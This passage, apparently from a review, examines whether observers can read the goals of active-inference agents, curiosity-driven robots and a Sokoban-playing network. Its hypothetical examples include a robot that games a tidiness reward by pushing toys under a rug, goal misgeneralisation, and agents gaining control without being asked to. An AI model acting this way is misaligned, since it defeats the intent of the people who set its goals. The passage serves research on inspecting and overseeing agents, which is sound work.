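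The agent's move also depends on how far ahead it plans. If the original agent could look two moves ahead and plan to act on what the cue showed, the preferences alone would favour the cue, by 2.408 to 2.813. The choice rule matters as well. If the agent chose at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−*G*), a temperature of 1, it would visit the cue only 38 per cent of the time and each arm 31 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, it would visit the cue 79 per cent of the time. An observer can easily look up the preferences, but predicting even one move in a three-way maze also requires knowing the world model, the planning horizon and the choice rule.

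### Control that nobody listed as a preference

Wilson and colleagues use the maze to study empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will observe. Formally, it is the greatest amount of information that the agent's action can carry about its next observation:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t; O_{t+1})$$

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits one learns about the observation *O* by finding out the action *A*. The maximum is taken over every possible way *p*(*a*) of choosing actions. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions if each action leads to a distinct observation, and zero if they all lead to the same one.

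At the start of the maze, Left and Right offer the same gamble between cheese and shock, so they count as one action. Visiting the cue is the only other distinguishable option, so empowerment is 1 bit. In the trap, nothing the agent does makes any difference, so empowerment is 0. After visiting the cue, the agent knows what each of its three actions will produce, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

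Wilson and colleagues argue from this that designers need not add control as an objective, because it grows as a by-product of curiosity. Minimising expected free energy leads the agent to learn about its surroundings, and an agent that knows more about them can reliably bring about a wider range of outcomes.

The step from knowledge to control is convincing in this maze, but the agent soon loses the control it gains. On its next move it takes the cheese, which is in a trap, and its empowerment drops to 0. The agent with squared preferences never gains any control, because it starts by entering an arm. The example shows that an agent can gain control without a preference for it, but not that such agents tend to accumulate control.

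The measured growth in empowerment also depends on how it is calculated. Wilson and colleagues use the agent's own beliefs, which they have set to match the real maze, and treat the agent as free to choose any action. If they took its preferences into account, an agent that strongly prefers cheese would have zero empowerment throughout, since it always does the same thing. They also note that the version of the maze in pymdp, a software library for active inference, describes each observation by position, reward and context, which gives 24 combinations. Because each action leads to a different set of these combinations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. They suggest measuring it only over the observations that the agent has preferences about.

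Whether or not the measure is a good one, an inspector would have to infer a tendency to gain control from the model as a whole, because it would not appear in the preference distribution. This matters more in larger systems, where seeking control could be dangerous.

### The case for legibility by design

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, make the boldest case that observers can inspect an active-inference agent. The factors in the agent's explicit model are labelled, so people can read each factor's contribution directly off the structure. At one level, they write, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem", because observers have direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how it updates them. They propose adding higher layers that take the lower layers' inferences as input, so that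 the system could track the reasons for its own decisions and report them.

Wilson and colleagues describe the same advantage. The agent updates its beliefs, uses its preferences to score plans, and then acts, and an observer can check every step. If the agent does something surprising, the cause must be a false belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption in the model, since the rule for choosing between plans is fixed.

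In the T-maze, anyone can look up where the agent believes the cheese is and compare that with where it actually is. This is an improvement over the grid experiment, where probes recovered a blurred map from the language model.

People can also compute what an agent will do next without an explicit model. Developers can copy a language model, put it in any situation they can simulate and see what it does. The explicit model is better because each number has a fixed role, so an observer can change one preference, leave the beliefs alone, and work out how the agent's behaviour would change and why. Arghal and colleagues had little success with such edits in a language model.

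An explicit preference should also protect against the mistake made by the robot that piled toys by the door. An agent with a fixed preference for "toys in the box" would notice that the box had moved, update its belief about the box's location, and plan a new route, because its preference never depended on the door. This works only as long as the agent can still recognise the box, which becomes important once a trained network does the recognising.

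Wen (2025) favours active inference on safety grounds, but argues in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* that in complex environments, numerical preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights". Wen proposes expressing the whole agent in natural language. Its observation model would consist of sentences about what to expect in which circumstances, and its preferences would be statements such as an instruction to keep solutions simple while passing every test. A language model would compare plans by reasoning in words about two equivalent versions of the expected-free-energy formula until both led to the same ranking. Preferences would pass down a hierarchy of such agents, with human values at the top.

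Wen ran no experiments, and lists as an open problem the proposal's assumption that natural language makes a system more transparent. This doubt seems serious, because although people can read the sentence, a pretrained language model would determine what it implies for each plan, and the model's written reasoning might omit what actually determined the result. Comparing two formulas doesn't help much, because the same network interprets both. The proposal makes the preferences readable but moves the difficulty described in the previous section to the step that applies them.

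### How the form of a preference changes behaviour

An observer can misjudge an agent even if its tables stay small and numerical and every label is accurate, as an experiment in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) shows. The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid, and their goal was the bottom right corner. They always knew where they were but had to learn where each action led. Each agent planned four moves ahead, so it had 256 plans to compare, six of which reached the goal.

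Torresan and colleagues gave all the agents the same destination but expressed it in four ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft one spreads it out, with more on squares closer to the goal. Each preference either stayed the same at every step or changed from step to step to lay out a route, which they call goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

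With a hard preference and a laid-out route, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with a soft preference and a route took longer to learn, and some failed in several later episodes. Without a route, the success rate fell sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered. At least 60 per cent of these agents reached the goal in most of the remaining episodes. They also learned more about the grid and found all six ways to the goal.

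The collapse came from a quirk in the preference term. Torresan and colleagues use a rearranged form of the score, in which preferences enter through risk, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between where the agent predicts it will be and where it prefers to be. An agent that has hardly ever tried a plan doesn't know where it leads, so its prediction is spread over many squares. This vague prediction has lower risk than a confident prediction of the wrong square.

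Suppose the preference assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A move then has a risk of 4.61 if the agent knows it will end on a wrong square, 0.08 if the agent knows it will end on the goal, and 1.91 if the agent considers all nine squares equally likely. A familiar route that crosses three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.90, while four unpredictable moves total only 7.62. The term that is supposed to represent the agent's goal thus gives a lower risk to an unknown plan than to one the agent knows will get there. If the preference instead moves along the route with the agent, the familiar plan's total falls to 0.33 and the problem disappears.

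Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the terms in the formula that encourage exploration. It weakens as the agent learns where the untried plans lead, so it isn't lasting. Still, a designer who specified a destination also gave the agent some curiosity, and an inspector would not have seen it in the preference distribution.

The agents did better than their ranking of plans suggested because they didn't simply follow the most probable plan. For each possible action, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with it, then took the action with the highest total. All six successful plans begin with a move down or to the right, so their probabilities supported the same two actions. An observer who treated the top-ranked plan as the agent's intention would often have been wrong about its next move. The observer could still have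 read the agent's goal, the bottom right corner, from its preference distribution, whereas nobody can look up a language model's goal this way.

But who makes sure that the corner is the right destination? According to Torresan and colleagues, specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Soft preferences correspond to frequent rewards, and hard ones to rare rewards. The correspondence has a mathematical basis in Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues' *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020). Designers can turn rewards into preferences by making the probability of each outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature. As that temperature approaches zero, only the outcomes with the highest reward keep any probability. (Squaring the preferences in the T-maze was the same as halving this temperature.)

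An active-inference agent is therefore as open to specification gaming as any other agent. A tidying robot with an explicit preference for ceiling-camera images without toys will push the toys under the rug, even if an observer can easily read that preference.

### The largest tasks so far

All of this evidence comes from worlds with a handful of states. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, October 2026) notes that researchers mostly run active-inference agents in small worlds with discrete states and actions, and that versions for continuous worlds have been demonstrations with very few dimensions. Its own benchmark is a game in which the agent slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to meet one falling ball. Even this is a step up from earlier active-inference work on games like Pong, which used grids of 5 by 6 and 8 by 4 squares.

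Heins and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, tested their agent on a wider variety of tasks. It learned ten simple video games from screen pixels, with 10,000 steps of play for each, and outperformed popular reinforcement-learning systems given the same amount of play. The researchers had not tried it on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.

*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) seems to cover the most demanding tasks. It describes a program that controls a mobile robot with an arm in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. The program's upper level chooses among a set of skills, and its lower level moves the whole body to carry them out. Without prior training, the program beat leading alternatives on all three long tasks in the benchmark. The paper presents this as the first evidence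 that active inference can cope with modern robotics benchmarks. By then, vision-language-action models were already controlling robots in real homes.

An agent that handles a larger task can still be readable. *AXIOM* contains no neural network. One part groups pixels into objects, another sorts the objects' movements into types such as falling or bouncing, and a third learns which circumstances lead to which movement and to a reward. Heins and colleagues can draw the learned components on the game's screen to see which situations they apply to. The agent discovers these components itself, so they lack the labels Albarracin and colleagues describe, but a person can work out what many of them stand for much more directly than with a probe.

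However, the results from Heins and Pezzato and their colleagues are about performance. Both groups work at VERSES, as do several of the researchers who made the 2023 case for legibility. A blind test like *AuditBench* would be more informative. One team could plant an odd preference or a false belief in an agent of this size, and another could try to predict its behaviour from the tables.

### A readable table with unreadable contents

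An agent that handles camera images usually needs a trained network. The game in *JAXbounce* shows how this affects a preference. Kaul and colleagues gave their agents a single preference, for a collision signal close to 1. In one version, the agent receives four numbers that give the positions of the ball and bat and the collision signal. In another, it receives only an image, which a small pretrained neural network converts into the same four numbers.

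The preference is equally explicit in both versions, but in the second it refers to one of the network's outputs. If the network misclassifies near misses as collisions, they will satisfy the agent's preference, and the agent will have good reason to aim for them. To find out what counts as a "collision" for this agent, an inspector has to study the network or test it on many images.

Even without a network, the agent's target of 1 needs some interpretation. Kaul and colleagues tuned the signal to peak near 0.5 when the bat meets the ball perfectly, so the agent can never observe the value it aims for. They count anything above 0.4 as a success. The unreachable target does no harm in the game, where higher is always better, but a reader who took it literally would conclude that the agent fails every time.

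The same dependence weakens the protection against goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the tidying robot has an explicit preference for "toys in the box" and uses a network to judge from camera images whether the toys are in the box. If the box stood by the door in every training image, the network may have learned to output "in the box" whenever toys lie by the door. The robot would then pile toys by the door even though its preference distribution is correct. An inspector who checks only the preferences will miss the error, because it lies in the robot's perception.

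Learned preferences raise a further difficulty because nobody has written them in a table. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021), an agent learns its preferences from the behaviour of experts. The designer doesn't have to specify them, but the agent has to infer a goal from behaviour and faces the same ambiguity as a human observer.

Other agents learn their preferences from experience, so they combine an explicit preference component with something closer to developmental learning. Usually, the agent starts with a count of 1 for every kind of observation or hidden state, adds to the count each time it meets one, and takes each kind's share of the total as its preference. An agent with counts of 13 for grey, 4 for red and 3 for green has a preference of 0.65 for grey. The agent comes to prefer whatever it has met most often. *Demystified and compared* tested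 this on a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, and some agents came to seek out holes because they had come across holes first.

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to agents that see images. Each agent first explores and trains a neural world model. The researchers then freeze the model, and the agent learns only its preferences, updating the counts at the end of each episode. They placed some agents in a small simulated room with grey walls, red and green floor tiles, and a layout that kept changing.

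The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started an episode next to a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the counts for grey walls built up, the small number of different states, and a world model that predicted well. The designers did not choose walls as a goal or reward the agents for looking at them.

How often the room changed also affected what kind of preferences the agents formed. In a two-dimensional version, agents whose map never changed kept to a small area and grew ever more confident that they preferred it. Agents ranged most widely when the map changed at an intermediate rate. When it changed at every step, they settled on two favourite states and headed straight for one of them, whatever the map looked like. To predict these preferences, an observer would have needed to know the agent's history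 as well as its learning rule.

An inspector could not have identified the preference for walls from the table alone. Each entry has a precise mathematical meaning, but when the agent learns preferences over hidden states, the entries refer to unnamed categories that the neural network formed during training. A reader can see from a high number that the agent seeks a state, but not what that state represents. To interpret the states, Sajid and colleagues projected them onto two dimensions, grouped them into clusters and looked at what a typical agent was doing in each cluster. They also measured how much of the agents' view each colour took up. They therefore relied on internal representations and behaviour, as researchers do with language models, although their network was far smaller and the room contained only three colours.

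Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that designers who give up the reward function lose their only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against the method wherever people need to control the agent's behaviour, as in self-driving vehicles, unless someone supervises how the agent forms its preferences.

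## What does a robot that sets its own goals come to want?

The agents that settled beside grey walls had no reward function, and nobody had told them what to prefer. Developmental roboticists often deliberately take the risk that a robot will develop preferences nobody chose. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually be able to do thousands of tasks, and nobody is going to write a reward function and a course of practice exercises for each one. So the designers write a rule for what is worth trying and leave the robot to find the tasks.

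What such a robot comes to want depends mainly on how it learns in stages from its own interactions. Its body determines what there is to learn. The rule it uses to set goals is explicit but, unlike the preference distributions in the last section, doesn't specify any outcome.

### Ways to score an experience

Intrinsic motivation is a learning signal that the agent generates itself. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) distinguishes signals based on novelty, on prediction and on competence.

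A novelty signal compares an experience with what the agent remembers. *tinyDSM* (2026), a framework for very small robots, gives each skill a novelty value *n* that falls when the robot practises the skill and recovers when it does something else:

$$n_t = \begin{cases} (1-\beta)\,n_{t-1} & \text{if the robot practises the skill} \\ n_{t-1} + \gamma\,(N_{\max} - n_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

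With a decay rate *β* of 0.5, a growth rate *γ* of 0.1 and a maximum of 1, one practice session halves the novelty of a new skill to 0.5. One step without practice then raises it to 0.55.

Prediction-based signals require a world model. The agent predicts its next sensor readings *ŝ*, compares them with the actual readings *s*, and computes the squared error. It can then use the error itself as a reward, or it can use learning progress, which is how far the average error has fallen:

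$$e_t = \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad LP_t = \bar{e}_{t-\tau} - \bar{e}_t$$

The bar stands for an average over recent trials. Oudeyer and colleagues typically average over about 25 trials and compare the result with the same average from 15 trials earlier.

A competence signal does the same for success. If *p*(*g*) is the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching goal *g*, growth in competence is

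$$C_t(g) = p_t(g) - p_{t-\tau}(g)$$

According to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, some algorithms instead generate high motivation whenever the chance of success is low. An agent using such an algorithm could keep trying forever to do something impossible.

Using error as a reward has a similar flaw. Suppose a robot can either watch a television that shows only static or push a ball around.

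| Activity | Average error 15 trials ago | Average error now | Reward for error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pushing the ball, while learning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pushing the ball, once mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A robot that seeks prediction error will watch static indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an error-seeking robot that keeps driving fast into a wall because it can't predict the bounce. A robot that seeks learning progress will push a ball until it can predict where the ball will go, and then look for something else. Oudeyer and colleagues see learning progress as a way to capture the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's observation that people find a moderate level of novelty most rewarding.

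A robot can also mismeasure its learning progress. If it compares its current error with its error a moment ago, regardless of what it was doing then, switching from the static to the mastered ball lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.05. The robot counts this as progress of 0.75, far more than the 0.20 from real learning, although it has learned nothing from the switch. Oudeyer and colleagues expect such a robot to seek out sudden changes of activity. To prevent this, the robot has to compare errors from similar situations, so it first has to work out which situations are alike.

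### The robot dog on the play mat

Their program does this by storing every experience and dividing the space of sensor readings and possible actions into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. To choose an action, the robot generates some candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It occasionally acts at random, and it looks only one step ahead.

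Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the program on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy that moved at random, stood still or jumped to the robot, depending on the frequency of the sound. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, the easiest case to predict because the distance was always near zero. It then moved on to the frequencies that stopped the toy, where it had to learn how its own wheels changed the distance. It rarely chose the frequencies that made the toy move at random. In 100 runs, it learned the effect of its wheels on the distance about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

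The researchers could understand some of what this robot had learned. It made its first cut at a sound frequency of 0.35, close to 0.34, where one of the toy's real ranges began. But the robot had only three action settings and one sensor, and Oudeyer and colleagues warn that their method of cutting produces many regions that people cannot easily interpret.

The main experiment put a physical AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or merely see. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, hit with a leg, and crouch to bite, and it set these movements with five numbers. Three yes-or-no sensors detected an object in view, something in its mouth, and something swinging in front of its face. It started with no information about how its movements affected its sensors. It had to discover, for example, that hitting a toy registered only if it was looking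 at the toy, because the sensor for swinging objects was in its head.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe most fully, the dog went through these phases:

1. It did a bit of everything and hardly ever managed to bite or hit a toy.
2. It stopped biting and hitting, and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It hit in all directions.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which kept entering and leaving its view.
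6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, often with success, in two separate periods.
7. It hit the toy that could be hit, again often with success.

Nobody had programmed the dog to bite or hit those toys. It did so because its predictions were improving fastest there.

A run with the real dog took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the mat on them, and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. In 34 per cent of these runs, the dog looked around first and then went from badly aimed to well-aimed attempts at both biting and hitting. It reached a period of regular, successful biting in every run, but did the same for hitting in only 78 per cent. It usually concentrated on biting before hitting, which fits their difficulty, since a bite takes three numbers to specify and a hit takes four. There were exceptions, including a run where the dog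 was hitting the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else.

All 200 runs used the same rule, body and mat. Someone who knew these could have predicted that the dog would tend to move from simple to complicated activities, but not whether it would become good at hitting in a given run. In about one run in five, it didn't. The difference presumably came from chance actions early on, which affected what the dog learned and therefore where it could still make progress.

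If the dog came to want the toy in its mouth, it didn't want it for long, since it turned to other things when they offered more progress. The drive to keep up learning progress lasted, and Oudeyer and colleagues compare it to the drives that maintain food or heat. An observer who watched only the biting phase would have wrongly predicted more biting. In this case, the written rule was a better guide to the long run than the behaviour was, while the reverse was true of the robot that piled toys by the door.

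### Inventing a goal and practising it

Some agents choose an outcome before they act. Researchers call these agents autotelic, which *HERAKLES* (2025) defines as able to generate, select and train on their own goals. Such an agent might pick the goal "cup on the shelf", try to achieve it, and give itself a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then updates its estimate of its chance of success and picks another goal, for instance the one it is improving at fastest.

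The selection rule can be very short. In *tinyDSM*, the robot always practises the skill *o* with the highest product of three factors:

$$m(o) = n(o)\cdot p(o)\cdot d(o), \qquad d(o) = \log_2\Big(2 + \sum_{k} f(k)\Big)$$

Here *n* is novelty, and *p* is a progress factor that rises as the robot gets better at the skill and drops once it passes a threshold. The difficulty factor *d* adds up the robot's performance *f* on each prerequisite skill *k*, so the robot favours skills whose prerequisites it has already mastered.

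For example, a robot might have mastered driving straight but still be learning to follow a wall, with a novelty of 0.5 for both skills. Under settings we made up, driving straight has a progress factor of 0.8 and, with no prerequisites, a difficulty of 1, so its total is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Wall-following has a progress factor of only 0.6, but it builds on two fully mastered skills, so its difficulty is log₂ 4 = 2 and its total is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6. The robot practises wall-following because it has the higher total.

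Anyone with the robot's current numbers can do this calculation. The numbers change with every practice session, but as long as the skills come from a fixed list, an observer can at least go through it. An agent that makes up its own goals has no such list, so what an observer can read depends heavily on the form the goals take.

### Goals as sentences, as pictures and as points

A sentence such as "put the toys under the sofa" is the easiest kind of goal to inspect, because a person can read it and object before the robot moves. But it doesn't specify how the robot will decide that it has succeeded, or guarantee that the part of the system that moves the arm has learned to do what the words mean. *HERAKLES* has this division, with a language model that selects skills and a controller below it, although the two levels learn jointly.

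Other robots use a target state, often a picture, as the goal. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes LEXA, a system that takes images from its own memory and learns to bring about the scenes they show. A picture is more concrete than a sentence, but it includes everything in view and doesn't mark which part matters. An image of an arm above a box with a blue cube inside could mean that the cube should be in the box or that the arm should be in that position. When Cartoni and colleagues tested their robots with image goals, they had to decide for themselves which part mattered, and they checked the joint angles for some images and the position of a cube for others.

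The least readable goals are points in a latent space. A network learns to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, and the goal is one such list. Some networks can also turn the numbers back into a picture, which helps, but the picture can show only what the network has kept. If the compression loses small objects, a tidy table and the same table with a broken glass beside it may be encoded as the same goal. An observer would have to test the network on many scenes to find out what it loses, much as the researchers had to group and examine the unnamed states of the agents that preferred grey walls.

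This seems to imply that robots should set their goals in words, and recent work uses language models for this. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that explores by following tasks a language model generates. Voyager stores the skills it has checked in the form of program code, so people can read both its goals and its skills. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that curiosity methods usually reward single actions, whereas a language model can write out a whole task.

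But the origin of such goals is harder to identify than the goals themselves. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* acknowledges that the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, always constrains the goals, even if it only tells the agent to "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". With an instruction that vague, most of the choice must come from the model. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) tested a similar case by giving language-model agents a memory, a way to message an operator, and the instruction "do what you want". The agents built projects, systematically studied their own workings, or developed philosophical ideas. Which of the three an agent did depended on the model, and the tendencies were stable over repeated runs.

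Nobody could have predicted those tendencies from the instruction, which was the same for every agent, though someone who had watched a particular model before could have made a good guess. A robot that gets its goals from a language model therefore has readable goals, but it also takes on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training, and those are hard to find. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) shows that the robot's designers also can't assume it will choose goals as a person would.

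### Sorting fruit in two kitchens

All of these systems can learn many things that nobody needs. In a laboratory with three toys, a curious robot will probably learn the skills its user later asks for, but in a house there is far more to learn than the robot ever could. Baldassarre and colleagues try to keep the robot's freedom to set goals while tying those goals to what people want. They use "desire" to mean the robot's internal representation of a person's purpose. A desire is a "need" if a designer built it in and a "mission" if the robot learned it.

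Suppose the purpose is to have fruit sorted into different containers.

| Where the objective is | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the person's mind, for any setting | Purpose | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| In the person's mind, for one kitchen | User-goal | The sight of bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case |
| In the robot, for any setting | Desire | A mission to have fruit sorted; a need to collect images of fruit |
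| In the robot, for one kitchen | Robot-goal | The sensor readings that the sorted fruit would produce |
| In the world | State-goal | The bananas and pineapples in their places |

In another kitchen, the same purpose and mission might mean putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

The person and the robot perceive a kitchen through different senses, so nobody can compare their goals directly. Baldassarre and colleagues compare them through the physical world instead. Let *S*<sub>user</sub>(*d*) be the set of states in setting *d* that fulfil the person's purpose, and *S*<sub>robot</sub>(*d*) the set that fulfil the robot's desire. The two are aligned if

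$$S_{\text{robot}}(d) = S_{\text{user}}(d) \quad \text{for every setting } d$$

They call this triangular alignment, and accept that a partial match may still make the robot useful. If the robot's set is too small, the robot will overlook some acceptable ways to sort the fruit, which is a nuisance at most, but if the set is too large, some outcomes will meet the robot's goal and not the person's. The robot can be of some use only if the person wants at least one of the outcomes it aims for, and the person can trust it unsupervised only if they want all of them.

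The "every setting" requirement is also hard to meet. A robot that learned in a kitchen with bananas and oranges might have acquired the goal of separating long things from round ones. In that kitchen, the set of states that satisfies its goal matches its owner's exactly. In a kitchen with apples and oranges, it will put all the fruit in one bowl. This is another case of goal misgeneralisation, and no amount of checking in the first kitchen would reveal it unless somebody brought in another fruit.

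The formal definition of a mission does not solve this. Baldassarre and colleagues define it as the set of points in the robot's own representation that an alignment function maps onto the person's purpose. A mission is then aligned by definition if the robot has the right function, but they started with the problem of how the robot could learn that function. In an illustrative scenario, the user says "Robot: well done!" when the robot has done what was wanted. Such praise fits many missions, just as the reward in the toy box story fitted both the box and the door.

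Needs are easier to understand. The robot in the scenario starts with an empty mission and two needs. One gives it a utility of 1 for being where it sees a smiling person. The other applies only when it touches the charger, and gives a utility of 1 minus the battery level, so a battery at 0.3 gives 0.7. Before anyone assigns it a task, the robot visits the person by day and recharges when its battery is low. An observer could have predicted this behaviour from the two needs. Designers can also rank needs, so that a need not to hurt people, for example, must be fully satisfied before anything else affects what the robot does. How well these needs work is limited by how well the robot can recognise that someone is hurt or smiling.

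### A purpose put to the test

Cartoni and colleagues tested a version of this idea in simulation. Their robot is an arm on a table, surrounded by a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes, which it sees through a 64-by-64-pixel camera. A user says something like "learn to manipulate blue objects". One program transcribes the speech, another lists the objects in view, and a language model picks out the relevant ones. The arm then starts exploring near one of them.

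The robot still gets a curiosity reward when its several predictors disagree, since disagreement suggests that it has found something new. But this is now only one of three equally weighted rewards. The robot also gets a reward when its gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and another when it has raised the object by at least 5 centimetres.

After training, the researchers gave the robot 24 goals as images, which it had not seen as goals while exploring. Six were postures, two involved reaching for a cube, eight pushing one, and eight picking one up and placing it in a box. The researchers trained the robot three times for each purpose, once with blue and once with green as the relevant colour. For comparison, they trained LEXA nine times, along with their own reconstruction of ALAN, a related system whose code was not available.

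On goals that involved the relevant cube, the robot with a purpose clearly outperformed both alternatives. It learned to pick up that cube and place it in a box, which the others did not begin to learn. It lost some performance on the other cube. All the systems did about equally well on postures, though ALAN did slightly worse.

The result is good evidence that a spoken request can direct a robot's exploration, though three runs per condition is few. It is weaker evidence about purposes in general. A reward for lifting a cube is close to a reward for picking it up, so the researchers had supplied much of the skill that the other systems failed to learn. Cartoni and colleagues point out that the robot also got better at pushing, which they had not rewarded directly. They did not test alignment in the sense of the fruit example, since they never changed the setting or checked whether the robot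 also aimed for things the user didn't want. Their rewards would allow such aims. A robot that held the blue cube in the air would keep earning two of the three rewards in full, and only curiosity would lead it to put the cube down.

For an inspector, the most useful addition is the list of relevant objects. It is short, written in plain words, and available before the robot starts to learn, so a person can correct it if the language model has picked the wrong cube. The inspector can also read the request and the three rewards in advance, but not most of the goals the robot will practise. Those goals are images from the robot's own memory, and most of that memory doesn't exist yet when training starts. A person could look through the images as they accumulate and delete some before the robot practises them, although with a robot that never stops learning, that job would never end. Even if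 a curiosity drive fits on one line of code that anyone can read, nobody can list in advance the goals it will generate, because they depend on what the robot experiences and learns.

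## Can researchers find goals inside the networks of game-playing agents and robots?

Nobody can list a curious robot's goals in advance, but an inspector could still look inside its network for the goals it is pursuing now. Researchers have tried this on systems that are much more like such a robot than a chatbot is: a puzzle-playing agent that learned from reward alone, simulated flies that had only intrinsic motivation, and robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models.

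Researchers who look inside a network may find a plan, an instruction or a lasting goal. Suppose someone tells the tidying robot to put the toys in the box. Its network may then hold a plan, such as going round the sofa to fetch the ball. That plan should change if someone moves the sofa. The network may also hold the instruction, which came from outside and should disappear when the owner asks for something else. A lasting goal is an outcome that the robot keeps working towards even when the route, the room and the instruction change. Unintended drives last by definition, so an inspector can't tell from a robot's plan or instruction whether it has any.

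As with language models, decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers also edit the network's activity and see whether its behavior changes. Almost any network will behave differently when damaged, so a change in behavior isn't enough evidence by itself. According to *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting everything else.

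### The plans of a puzzle player

In the game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. The network had no body, no explicit preferences and no separate world model to plan with. The study is therefore evidence about networks trained from scratch, not about embodiment or development.

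The board has 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. Each of the network's three layers keeps a list of 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might record two facts about the future: from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, and in which direction it will next push a box off it. The answer in each case is up, down, left, right or never. To get the right answers for training their probes, the researchers recorded what the agent did in 3,000 games.

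The probes were linear. For each answer *k*, a probe multiplies the square's 32 numbers by a separate set of 32 weights, *w<sub>k</sub>*, and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. With five possible answers, a probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. The researchers checked this by training other probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. Most of the information about future moves must therefore have come from the network's own computation.

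When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games the network dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate while it waited.

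The same weights can also write to the network. To make it treat a square as belonging to answer *k*, the researchers added the weights to the square's numbers *g*:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent had two routes and 200 where a box had two routes, and repeated everything with random weights of similar size.

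| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly from one set to the next. They may have worked so often because an agent put off the short route, even by chance, has only one other way to go. The trained probes still did much better, most clearly in the third layer. This result is much clearer than the one Arghal and colleagues got from a language model in a maze, where edits to a single layer barely affected the model's moves. But the Sokoban network was easier to study, because its internal layout mirrors the board and the researchers knew where to look for each square.

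Bush and colleagues found a plan inside the network and showed that the network used it. But their edits changed only the route. The agent still had to put every box on a target for an edit to count as a success, and nobody looked for a part of the network that represents the goal of putting boxes on targets. Such a part may not exist, because a network could turn every board into a plan that ends at the targets without representing that goal in any one place.

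A decoded plan can still help an observer spot a mistaken goal before the agent acts on it. Suppose every target in training was next to a wall, and the network learned to push boxes to marked squares by walls. Its arrows would look sensible on the training boards. On a board with a target in the middle, an observer might see the arrows lead to the wrong square before the agent moved any boxes, whereas its behaviour would reveal the mistake only after an irreversible push. The observer would still need to think of trying such a board, as with the toy box that always stood by the door.

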